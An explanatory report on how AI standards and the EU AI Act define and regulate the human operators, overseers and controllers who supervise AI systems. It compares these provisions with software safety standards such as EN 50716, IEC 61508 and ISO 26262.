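# Requirements for human operators and supervisors in AI standards

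## What standards are and why some of them concern people

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents in which groups of experts set out how organisations should build, test, run and manage AI systems. Most of their text concerns the technology or the company behind it, but some concerns people, because many AI systems have a human supervisor who can step in when the system goes wrong. This might be a bank employee who reviews automated loan refusals, or a technician who remotely oversees a group of driverless cars. The provisions about people have become more important since 2024, when the European Union adopted its AI Act, which sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

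The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known international standards. Their joint drafting rules give the usual definition of a standard, which is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and does not require unanimity. A company has no duty to follow a standard until a law or a contract with a customer refers to it.

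### "Shall" and "should"

The verb in a standard's sentence determines how binding the sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, an objectively checkable criterion that an organisation has to meet in full before it claims conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. (The drafting rules reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law.) A company that trains nobody violates the requirement "The organisation shall train the people who monitor the system", but if the sentence said "should" instead, the company could still truthfully claim conformity.

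Some documents with official-looking numbers contain no requirements. An ISO or IEC Technical Report, for example, collects information and may include neither a "shall" nor a "should". This has legal consequences in Europe. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a document with only guidance and recommendations cannot support a legal presumption that a product complies.

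Two further drafting rules matter a good deal when a requirement applies to a person. The first is that committees should include only requirements that somebody can verify, so ISO/IEC forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Verifiable requirements are fairly easy to write for a steel beam because engineers have test methods for beams. "Sufficiently competent" is equally subjective until somebody specifies a task, a test and a pass mark.

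The other rule is to specify performance rather than design wherever possible. The drafting rules give the example of a table, for which a committee should specify the stability needed instead of requiring four wooden legs. For a human supervisor, a diploma or a fixed number of training hours is a design requirement, like the wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set the share of faults the person must catch in a realistic test. ISO and IEC concede that specifying performance can lead to long and costly testing, which is probably one reason committees so often settle for requiring training and experience when they write about people.

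### Who writes AI standards

The main international body that writes AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (usually called SC 42), a subcommittee run jointly by ISO and IEC. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts and vote. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation.

Europe has its own joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, set up in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national bodies. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO or IEC text in full, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards states a preference for international texts where these fit the law.

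The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional association, develops standards through its own working groups. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, warns that NIST's AI documents can overlap with international standards because they may arise from executive orders or US law. The chamber represents business and has an interest in fewer, more uniform rules, but its complaint that the various bodies use different terms for similar things is fair.

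Some standards bodies write for one industry. SAE International, for instance, publishes the widely used scale of driving automation levels for road vehicles. Horizontal standards are meant for all sectors. The Joint Research Centre expected the European AI standards to be mainly horizontal, with sector-specific requirements added where necessary. Appliance safety standards follow this pattern, with a general part and separate parts for electric irons, dishwashers and other products. A sector profile similarly adds one domain's tasks, limits and thresholds to a horizontal AI standard.

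### What a standard can be about

A standard can address several different objects, and each bears on the human supervisor in a different way.

| Object | What the provisions fix | Example | Bearing on the person who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Properties of the thing itself | ISO 13850, on emergency stop functions for machinery | Provides a control that the person can use |
| Process | Activities by which people make, run and maintain something | ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, on the software life cycle | Can include a review that somebody has to carry out |
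| Management system | How an organisation sets policy, assigns roles, provides resources and audits itself | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI | Makes the organisation responsible for having competent staff |
| Organisation | Fitness of a body for a particular job | ISO/IEC 17024, on bodies that certify people | Governs whoever examines the person |
| Person | Knowledge and skill that an individual has to demonstrate | ISO 9712, on inspectors who look for hidden flaws in materials | Sets a threshold for the person directly |

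A company can hold a certificate for its AI management system even if an employee operating one of its AI systems has never been tested on that system. To issue the certificate, an auditor examines the company's arrangements for ensuring that staff are competent, perhaps including a sample of training records.

European work on checking AI has so far concentrated on products and organisations. In December 2024 JTC 21 published a technical report on conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. The text in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes persons among the things that can be assessed, but none of the chapters that follow deals with certifying them. Those chapters cover certifying management systems; inspection, testing, verification and validation; and certifying products, processes and services. Technical reports are not binding,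 so the omission has no legal effect, but it suggests that certifying persons was not among the committee's priorities.

### Certification of persons

A system for certifying people does exist, however, and other fields use it widely. Its general rules are in ISO/IEC 17024, whose third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), was published in March 2026. A scheme owner, which may be a government, the certification body itself or another organisation, defines a job and the competence it requires. Candidates who meet the entry conditions then take an examination, which may be written, oral, practical or observational. The certification body issues those who pass a certificate for that job, reassesses them periodically and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

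ISO and IEC define competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Under that definition, attending a course does not by itself make someone competent. The standard uses "qualification" to mean demonstrated education, training or work experience. In many safety-critical jobs, the word has a stronger meaning, which is a documented finding, based on a test or assessed experience, that a person can do a defined job. A licence goes further because the law forbids anyone to do the job without one, and an authority can take it away.

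ISO/IEC 17024 contains no competence criteria for any occupation, including AI supervision, so each certification scheme has to set its own. ISO/IEC note that alternatives to certification can still be necessary in public services and government operations. The new edition includes requirements for certification bodies that use AI in their own work, and it accepts AI systems as invigilators that watch candidates for cheating. IAS (2026), an American accreditation service, cites a 36-month transition period for existing certification bodies.

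### How a voluntary standard gains legal force in Europe

In European product law, legislators write the essential requirements and standards bodies work out technical ways to meet them. A standard developed this way at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It issued the request for the AI Act in May 2023, before the law was final, and later revised it. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, record keeping, cybersecurity and human oversight. JTC 21 then drafts the standards. The Commission says its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and counsellors but take no part in the drafting. Once a draft is ready, the national standards bodies put it out for public enquiry, collect comments and vote on it. They normally vote again on the final text. After the standard is published,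 the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*.

Once that reference is made, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity. It shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system's compliance has to show where it fails. A company may still choose another route to compliance, but then it has to show that its system meets the requirements.

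The first standard to go through this process for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the *Official Journal* reference five days later, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

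The Commission asked for a new text instead of using the existing ISO/IEC 42001 because the two have different aims. The Joint Research Centre observed that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. The AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. This difference also affects human supervision, since a firm may want a supervisor who prevents expensive mistakes, while a person whose loan the system refused needs one who prevents unfair mistakes.

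The standards took longer to prepare than legislators had planned, and the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, list this delay among the reasons for the amendment. The Act now applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) updated on 21 October 2026.

CEN and CENELEC had already tried to save time with an exceptional and temporary measure, described in their October 2025 *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If the enquiry on a draft goes well, the national bodies skip the second vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, because even a correct comment,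 for example that a training requirement is too vague to check, could have no effect on the first version to acquire legal weight.

Who takes part in the drafting is also disputed. On 27 November 2026, after a complaint about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to act. Participation matters for human oversight because the people who will do the supervising are mostly employees. The European Trade Union Confederation can comment on JTC 21's drafts as a partner organisation, Smith notes, but the countries hold the votes.

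Harmonised standards under the AI Act help providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as being for "organizations that provide AI systems". The presumption in the European Commission's standardisation request likewise attaches to high-risk AI systems, not to the person on duty at the hospital or bank that bought one. A provider can build in a clear display and a stop button and write good instructions, but a harmonised standard for the system can leave largely open whether the person on duty is able to use them.

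### The person who watches

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the car keeps its own speed and distance from the vehicle in front, while the driver watches the road, ready to brake if the system misses something. The driver no longer has to adjust the speed constantly, but must keep paying attention and, on rare occasions, make a quick and correct decision.

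People in that position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. Anyone who uses a spelling checker has probably accepted a wrong correction, or missed "form" in place of "from" because the checker did not underline it. Researchers have studied the effect in trained professionals as well as in casual users. In higher-stakes systems, it can lead to a missed tumour or a wrongly refused benefit.

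Supervisory control therefore makes a person responsible for catching errors under conditions that make them easy to miss. A committee that counts human oversight as a safeguard assumes certain things about what that person knows, notices and has the power to do. It can write those assumptions into the standard as testable requirements ("shall") or as recommendations ("should"), or it can leave them unstated. This report examines what standards require of the people they rely on to catch an AI system's errors.

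## Who counts as an operator, a supervisor or an overseer

In everyday engineering usage, an operator is a person who runs or directs a system while it is in use, and a supervisor is the person who monitors the system in supervisory control. AI standards and laws rarely use the terms this way. Some of their role names describe a company's place in the supply chain, others cover anyone who interacts with the system, and at least one covers software as well as people.

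### Roles that describe organisations

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the main international vocabulary for AI. It groups the parties around an AI system into six stakeholder roles: AI provider, AI producer, AI customer, AI partner, AI subject and relevant authorities. A producer designs and develops the technology, a provider offers products or services that use it, and a partner contributes, for example, data, integration work or an audit. The consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025) notes that an AI customer is also called an AI user. The software vendor Holistic AI points out that one organisation can hold several roles at once.

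None of the six is a supervisor. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is an AI customer, and the vocabulary has no separate role for the employee who watches it. "User" is too broad to help much. *Terms and definitions*, a glossary from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources that borrows many ISO definitions, has its own entry for "AI user", which covers organisations, individuals and even other systems.

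The EU AI Act uses "operator" as an umbrella term for roles in the supply chain, rather than for the person at the controls. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an operator as "a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the term lets legislators write common provisions for the whole supply chain while keeping separate duties for each role. Other EU product law calls such companies "economic operators", which avoids confusion with the person at the controls. RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, adds that "users" and "affected persons" are not among the Act's actors.

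Economic operators are usually firms, but the Act's definitions of provider, deployer, importer and distributor all include natural persons. For example, a self-employed doctor who uses an AI system at work under their own authority is a deployer. A doctor who does the same work as a hospital employee is not, because the hospital holds the authority.

### Roles that describe individuals

The Act has a separate phrase for individuals, "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", or overseers for short. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* gives the underlying aim, which is that natural persons can oversee how high-risk systems function. A person becomes an overseer when the deployer assigns them oversight, and remains one even if they never check the system. An employee who regularly corrects a high-risk system without that assignment is not an overseer.

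The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, uses "designated person" instead. DIN published the German edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October. The edition's contents list also includes a "manual reviewer", who checks the results of remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The companion draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on "natural persons involved in review", who are apparently the same people. The draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management*, defines a "user" as any person who interacts with the system once it is deployed. This definition, which the committee adapted from a standard on consumer products, covers both trained supervisors and members of the public.

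ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls the party in charge a "controller" and defines it as an "authorized human or another external agent that performs a control". To control means to compare the system's output with the expected output and take corrective action when they differ. The controller does this through control points, which are parts of the interface such as a switch or a function that receives commands. A separate program that shuts down a model when its outputs leave a set range would qualify as a controller. The specification includes a diagram with a human figure, which according to a note does not necessarily represent a human.

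This neutrality is deliberate, since TS 8200 treats controllability as a technical precondition of human oversight. The later draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 and covers human control and monitoring specifically.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has the broadest category, "AI actors", which covers the organisations and individuals that play an active role in a system's life cycle, including those that deploy or operate it. The framework also calls for organisations to assess the proficiency of operators and practitioners, but it does not define either word. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a NIST outcome that is more precise about the job. It has organisations assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating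 a system that departs from its intended use. An organisation could give that responsibility to an engineer, a shift worker or a manager.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Another set of labels describes the person's position relative to the system's decisions. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used three of these labels in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The three are easiest to tell apart by what the person has to do and how much time they have to do it.

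A person in the loop has to act before the system's output takes effect. If a bank's system drafts a loan refusal letter, for example, the bank sends it only after an employee approves it. The system doesn't limit how long the employee can take to decide, but a manager can limit it by expecting sixty approvals an hour.

A person on the loop watches while the system acts and intervenes if something goes wrong, so doing nothing counts as consent. The person has to intervene between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. If there are ten seconds between them, and the person needs four to notice the sign and three to understand it, three are left to choose an action and carry it out. The expert group also counted intervention during the system's design as being on the loop, which muddles the term because a designer has months to intervene.

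A person in command decides whether to use the system, for which cases and within what limits. These decisions usually take days or weeks, and the person may never see an individual output.

These labels have limits. A person can be in the loop in name only. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". They also note that the parts of one machine can differ in autonomy. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves while a human picks the target, so a person can be in the loop for one function and outside it for another.

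The labels also don't obviously cover someone who checks decisions afterwards. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) observe in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique* that European law places human control sometimes before a decision and sometimes after it, for example when an affected person asks for a review. The draft prEN 18229-3 does include retrospective review as a category of oversight measure, alongside alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

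### Four functions behind one job title

A job title such as "AI operator" can refer to someone who runs a system, reviews its individual outputs, monitors it for failure, or answers for its deployment. In a bank's lending department, one employee might run the system by entering the applications and starting it. Another might review a proposed refusal against the applicant's file, and a third might monitor refusal rates from week to week to see whether the system as a whole has gone wrong. The head of lending, who chose to use the system and has to explain its results to the regulator, answers for the deployment.

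In a small firm one person may perform all four functions, but each requires different knowledge and information. A reviewer has to understand lending rules and the applicant's circumstances. Somebody who monitors for failure needs to see many cases together, because each refusal can look reasonable even when the system has begun refusing too many applicants from one district. Skill at reviewing is therefore weak evidence of skill at monitoring. Whoever answers for the deployment needs the power to change or end it, which the other three may not have.

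### Four test cases

The table applies the main definitions to four people who might all describe their work as "keeping an eye on the AI". All four are assumed to work for somebody else.

| Definition | Radiologist reading scans that an AI has ranked | Contractor grading a chatbot's answers | Programmer approving an agent's commands | Control-room worker watching driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
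| Stakeholder role in ISO/IEC 22989 | Hospital is the AI customer | Contracting firm may be an AI partner | Employer is the AI customer | Company is an AI customer or provider |
| Economic operator, AI Act | No | No | No | No |
| Overseer, AI Act | Only if the system is high-risk and the hospital assigns oversight | Normally no | Normally no | Normally no |
| User, draft risk standard | Yes | Only when interacting with the deployed system | Yes | Yes |
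| Controller, TS 8200 | Only with authority to change or switch off the ranking | No | Yes | Only with authority to send the vehicles instructions |
| AI actor, NIST | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A radiologist who reads scans in an order set by an AI system may not be supervising that system. The system orders the queue, and the radiologist interprets each scan. If the system wrongly puts a brain haemorrhage last, the radiologist may diagnose it correctly but several hours late. Catching that fault requires comparing waiting times with diagnoses across many patients, and the hospital may not have asked anybody to do so. If the hospital assigns oversight to the radiologist without providing those figures, the radiologist meets the definition of an overseer but will still find the fault hard to see.

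The contractor reviews individual outputs, but usually cannot stop or correct an answer before a customer reads it. The grades may improve a later version of the chatbot. That makes the contractor an AI actor in NIST's broad sense, but not a controller, because the contractor does not operate a control point. This classification could change, even if the contractor's daily work did not, if a deployer named the contractor as a designated person and relied on the grades as its retrospective review, because the deployer would then be using the grading as a safeguard.

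The clearest example of a controller is a programmer using a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task in many steps. In this example, the agent waits for permission before it runs a command. The programmer sets the task, reviews each command and should notice when the agent has started solving the wrong problem, so one person performs three of the functions. A freelancer may also be responsible for the deployment, and would then be a deployer under the AI Act. However, most coding tools fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, so its provisions on overseers would not normally apply to either of them. The programmer can move from in the loop to on the loop with one click, by letting the agent run commands without asking.

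The control-room worker comes closest to the engineering idea of a supervisor. The AI Act's overseer provisions do not apply directly, because the Act largely leaves road vehicles to their own approval rules. Whether the worker is a controller depends on whether the equipment includes a control point, such as a button that stops the vehicle. A video feed and a telephone are not control points. Sector rules make finer distinctions, for example between a remote driver and a remote assistant. The draft risk standard's "user" covers both this worker and a passenger who tells the car where to go.

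### Why a competence clause needs a named function

Suppose a standard requires the deployer to ensure that the people who oversee the system are competent. At the hospital, an auditor could accept the radiologist's specialist qualification as evidence, although it doesn't show whether the radiologist can detect a faulty ranking. At the company that runs the chatbot, the auditor would first have to decide whether the clause applied to the contractor. The same difficulty affects checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives a sample item on whether "the human oversight person" knows about their tendency to overtrust AI outputs. An auditor can tick that item only after finding out who that person is and which outputs they might overtrust.

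A competence clause cannot be applied until somebody has named the role and its functions. Once a committee has decided what a person does, it can say much more about what that person has to know. The contents list of the draft prEN 18229-3 offers some support for this. It has a separate clause on competency for the manual reviewer, whose task is narrow and well defined, but only a clause on training material for designated persons in general.

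There is still a reasonable case for broad terms. DIN summarises the draft's scope as "not specific to any particular sector", and a term such as "designated person" fits a bank, a hospital and a police force without a new standard for each. Narrow titles also become outdated, since few committees would have thought to list "person who approves an agent's commands" five years ago. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a similar division of labour in government, where policies stay general so that they can adapt to changing circumstances, and specialised agencies turn them into detailed rules.

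That division works only if somebody writes the detailed rules. Ho-Dac and Martinez found that EU laws before the AI Act required human control without defining its scope or tools, so companies had to work out the content alone and courts had to settle disputes. A horizontal standard can avoid this problem and keep its broad term by requiring the deployer to record, for each designated person, which of the four functions they perform, what information they see and which controls they may use. A bank and a hospital could both complete such a record, and an auditor could then test a particular person and task.

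## What software engineering process standards ask of people

Engineers who write railway software in Europe already work with something like the record of functions proposed above. Their standard names nine roles and lists the responsibilities and required skills for each. This and other software process standards are written mainly for the people who build software and those who check it. They also mention the people who operate it, but often only as readers of a manual.

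### The general standard for software

ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 covers all kinds of software from conception to disposal. Its current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), came out in April 2026. The final draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), contains thirty processes, two of which most directly concern the people who do the work.

The human resource management process makes the organisation responsible for supplying its projects with skilled staff. In the 2017 edition, this meant identifying the skills that projects need, recording the skills that staff already have, and providing any missing skills through training, mentoring or recruitment. The organisation decides which skills a role needs, so two firms can both follow the process and employ testers with very different skills.

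The operation process applies once the system is in use. In the 2017 edition, its outcomes included having trained, qualified operators available. The organisation had to define what training and qualifications operators needed, but did not have to include any particular subject or test. ISO/IEC/IEEE list operations among the processes they updated for the new edition. They define an operator as an "individual or organization that performs the operations of a system", so the word can mean a technician or the hosting company that employs one.

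Organisations may select the processes in 12207 that suit them, so how much of the standard affects operators depends on who adopts it. A company that only develops software can reasonably leave out the operation process, and the customer that runs the software may never have heard of 12207.

The AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 5338 (*Information technology*, 2023), takes its processes from 12207 and from a companion standard on systems in general, then modifies some and adds others for AI. The additions include data engineering and continuous validation, or checking whether a model in use still performs as it should. *ISO 5338 get to know the global standard on AI systems*, a guide by the consultancy Software Improvement Group, points out that even building the model falls under the existing implementation process.

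Continuous validation matters most for supervision because it makes monitoring for failure an organised task. However, an organisation is more likely to assign that task to an engineer than to the operator.

### Nine roles in railway software

The railway standard is EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). It covers software for signalling and trains, and replaces the better-known EN 50128. It applies mainly to new developments and major modifications. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards.

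EN 50716 ranks software by the risk its failure would create, from "Basic Integrity" up through four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). It divides the work among a requirements manager, designer, implementer, tester, verifier, validator, assessor, project manager and configuration manager. The tester runs the software and records where it departs from the expected results. The verifier checks that each project phase has delivered what it should. The validator judges whether the finished software is fit for its intended use. The assessor, who is outside the project team, evaluates both the software and the competence of the people who made it.

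The tables are more precise about duties than about competence. A tester, for example, must be able to derive test cases from a specification, choose a suitable test method and show "good observation skills". CENELEC sets no test or pass mark for any of these, and the last is about as subjective as "sufficiently strong". Naming the role still helps a good deal, because an assessor who knows that someone is responsible for deriving test cases can ask to see them.

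Suppliers have to keep documented evidence of each person's technical knowledge, qualifications, experience and training. Once an assessor or a certification has confirmed a person's competence, they have to show that they are maintaining it. The standard suggests a logbook showing that they regularly do the work correctly, but sets no interval for reassessment.

The rules on independence are stricter. A verifier or validator may not also be the requirements manager, designer or implementer, and people in those three roles may neither manage a validator nor report to one. At SIL 3 and SIL 4 the validator also may not report to the project manager, so that a manager with a deadline has less influence over the decision. Nobody may release the software for operation without the validator's authorisation, and the validator can demand further tests first. Few people who supervise AI systems have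 that combination of a defined task, a separate reporting line and the power to refuse.

None of the nine tables describes a train driver, a signaller or a control-room worker. Information for them comes through documents. The validation report must identify known deficiencies and their possible effects on use, and a release note for each installation's configuration data lists the restrictions on using the software. When an engineer later changes the software, the change record must include the impact on human interaction. The standard also requires a deployment manual, but it covers identifying and installing the right version.

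### Aircraft, industrial plant and cars

DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, sets objectives for the project to meet and requires independence for some of them, which usually means that somebody other than the author does the checking. The number of objectives rises with the seriousness of a failure. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, 30 of which require independence. Level D has 26, and only two require it. DO-178C relies on evidence about the software and on independent checks, and has no counterpart to the railway tables of competencies. It leaves requirements for pilots to the licensing rules.

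IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too far. The competence clauses in Part 1 of the 2010 edition apply to everyone responsible for an activity in the system's safety life cycle. The organisation must ensure that these people have suitable training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications, document their competence and keep reassessing it. When judging suitability, it has to consider factors such as the consequences of a failure and the novelty of the design. The final safety assessment has to be independent. Depending on the stakes, the assessor may need to be a separate person, department or organisation.

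The life cycle in IEC 61508 includes operation and maintenance, so these clauses cover the people who run the safety system as well as its designers. Under the standard, a person can be part of a safety-related system, for example by reading an alarm and closing a valve, but it doesn't specify what that person has to know or how many alarms they may miss.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Part 2 of the 2018 edition requires organisations to ensure that people doing safety work have skills that match their responsibilities, and it sets graded levels of independence for reviewers. The most interesting provision for human supervision is outside Part 2, in the method for deciding how rigorous the engineering has to be.

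*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes how engineers assign automotive safety integrity levels, which run from A to D. They rate each possible failure for the severity of the injuries, the likelihood of the driving situation and how easily the people involved could control it. For a failure that could cause life-threatening injuries in a very common situation, the function gets level D, the most demanding, if the failure is difficult to control, but only level B if it is simple to control.

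ISO 26262 classes a failure as simple to control if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and as normally controllable if at least 90 per cent could. This is close to a performance requirement for a human supervisor, which AI standards lack. The carmaker can count the driver's skill towards safety without having to teach or test the driver, and the standard can allow this because it assumes the driver is licensed and fit to drive. Lohn expects carmakers to be able to count on this skill less as cars become more automated, because drivers will be less available to step in.

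### Certifying individual engineers

None of these standards requires a software engineer to hold a personal certificate. ISO/IEC 24773 covers such certification. Its general part, published in 2019, builds on ISO/IEC 17024, the general standard for certifying people, and adds requirements for schemes that certify software and systems engineers.

The standard covers people who engineer systems, so it would not cover a worker who watches a system all day. A scheme for AI supervisors could use the same structure, but its owner would have to replace the engineering tasks with supervisory ones, such as noticing a wrong output in time.

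### Makers, checkers and operators compared

| Standard | Who it covers | Competence specified by role | Evidence about people | Independence | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, on which 5338 builds | Makers, checkers and operators | No, the organisation decides | Skills and training records | For quality assurance | Skills maintained, no interval |
| DO-178C | Makers and checkers | No | None specific to competence | Yes, for more objectives at higher levels | No |
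| EN 50716 | Makers, checkers and project managers | Yes, for nine roles | Documented knowledge, experience, qualifications and training | Yes, in detail | Continuous upkeep, no interval |
| IEC 61508-1 | Everyone responsible for a life cycle activity, including operation | No, but it lists factors to consider | Documented competence | For safety assessment | Continued, no interval |
| ISO 26262-2 | People doing safety work; another part assumes a licensed driver | No | Evidence of how the organisation manages competence | Yes, in grades | No interval |
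| ISO/IEC 24773 | Individual engineers | Yes, in each scheme | Assessment by a certification body | Certification body must be impartial | Yes, renewal |

The railway tables could give the impression that software standards specify requirements for people better than AI standards do, which is largely true for the people who build and check systems. Software standards are particularly strong on independence, which is easier to verify than competence because an auditor can check it on an organisation chart. They are weaker on competence. Of the five standards in the table that organisations apply to their own projects, only EN 50716 lists competencies for each role.

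Software engineering process standards mostly require no more of operators than AI standards do. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 and IEC 61508 cover operators but leave employers to define competence, much as the AI management standards ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 do. The draft European standard on human oversight includes a clause on training material for designated persons, whereas EN 50716 has no role table for drivers of trains that run the software.

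The comparison is a little unfair because EN 50716 covers only software and its interaction with the rest of the system. Other rules deal with drivers. The committee could leave drivers out because the industry had divided the work between the people who specify the software and the people who license its users.

### Where the manual runs out

Lohn uses automatic braking to explain how AI differs from conventional software. In the conventional version, a designer decides in advance how the car should respond to each combination of speed and radar reading. Programmers turn these decisions into code, and other engineers review and test the code against them. The manual's writer can use the same decisions to give the driver a finite list of things to learn, such as the speed at which the system switches off, which lamp signals a fault and what to do then.

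This arrangement has never been perfect. CENELEC acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove that reasonably complex safety software has no faults. Suppliers can also leave important information out of the manual. Boeing's original pilots' manual for the 737 MAX did not describe MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the nose down. After two crashes that killed 346 people, Boeing and the regulators added MCAS to the pilots' training. Boeing could have described it from the start, because its engineers knew what it was designed to do.

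EN 50716 has an annex on machine learning that explains why learned systems are hard to verify. Railway engineers normally break a system requirement down into smaller ones, trace each to a component and test it there. They can't do this with a trained model, because it learns its behaviour from examples, which probably don't cover every situation. Engineers also can't inspect the model's structure to find out how much their tests have covered, and a small change in a picture can completely change what the model recognises. CENELEC concluded in 2023 that no generally recognised good practice for verifying such systems had emerged.

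The supplier of a train camera system trained to detect obstacles on the track might find that it misses one obstacle in 500 in the test footage. That figure helps a railway decide whether to buy the system, but the driver can't use it to predict which obstacle the system will miss on a given trip.

An experiment by Lohn gives some idea of what the driver would face. He took a thousand photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, and degraded them in ten ways, each at ten strengths, including blurring, darkening and covering parts of the picture. He then ran them through five neural networks without retraining the networks. Accuracy often declined gradually instead of collapsing at a clear limit. All five networks were less accurate when many small patches, similar to falling snow, covered the image than when one large patch hid the same share of it. Their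 weaknesses also differed, with two comparatively stable when the brightness changed and two others when the picture was noisy.

These networks are old, and newer ones are more accurate. Lohn took the gradual decline as good news, because it suggested that AI was less brittle than its critics thought. But a gradual decline can be harder for a supervisor to notice than a complete failure, since a system whose error rate rises slowly from one in a hundred to one in twenty may look normal for hours. It also makes it hard to write a simple rule such as "do not use in snow". If models differ in their weaknesses, a driver's experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

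Suppliers can still publish error rates for each condition they have tested and revise them with every new version. But using those figures takes different skills from following a procedure. The driver has to judge whether tonight's weather resembles the tested conditions, and needs enough practice with real errors to recognise one. A driver's signature confirming they have read the manual is reasonable evidence that they know which lamp means a fault, but very weak evidence of either skill.

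### Should regulators treat AI as software or as an operator?

If a learned system behaves so little like specified software, regulators might examine it as they examine people, a possibility Lohn raised in 2020. AI is software, but it increasingly does work, such as driving, that regulators associate with operators, whom they certify through tests, hours of experience and continuing checks on fitness for duty. Lohn considered the operator approach a promising direction for research, but concluded that certifying AI as software was more suitable for the time being.

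One reason was that the authorities had designed their operator tests for humans, and these tests do not transfer easily to AI systems. His main argument was that copies of an AI system are the same, so one fault can affect a whole fleet, but one thorough round of testing also covers every vehicle in it. Human drivers differ, so they are unlikely all to make the same mistake, but no authority has the resources to examine each of them in depth.

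The software route demands very high reliability, as Lohn's arithmetic shows. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, among the least demanding aviation levels in his comparison, it would need an accuracy of about 99.999997 per cent. The best image classifiers of the time made more than one error per hundred images. The gap was enormous, though the calculation is rough, because few misread images would lead to an accident and DO-178C itself warns against treating software errors like random hardware failures.

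When an AI component is not reliable enough by itself, engineers can reduce the shortfall by combining several components, limiting where the system operates or giving a human the chance to intervene. Developers who follow software process standards therefore tend to end up relying on a human supervisor. They can cite that supervision to compensate for the AI's limited reliability, but the safety of the whole system then depends on how well the supervisor performs.

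Lohn's argument about copies assumes that the system in use is the one the testers examined. That still holds for a braking model frozen at the factory, but it holds less well for a general-purpose model that each customer supplies with different instructions, documents and tools. Two banks running the same model can, in practice, have two different systems. An AI agent that chooses its own steps over several hours can also encounter far more situations than any test could include.

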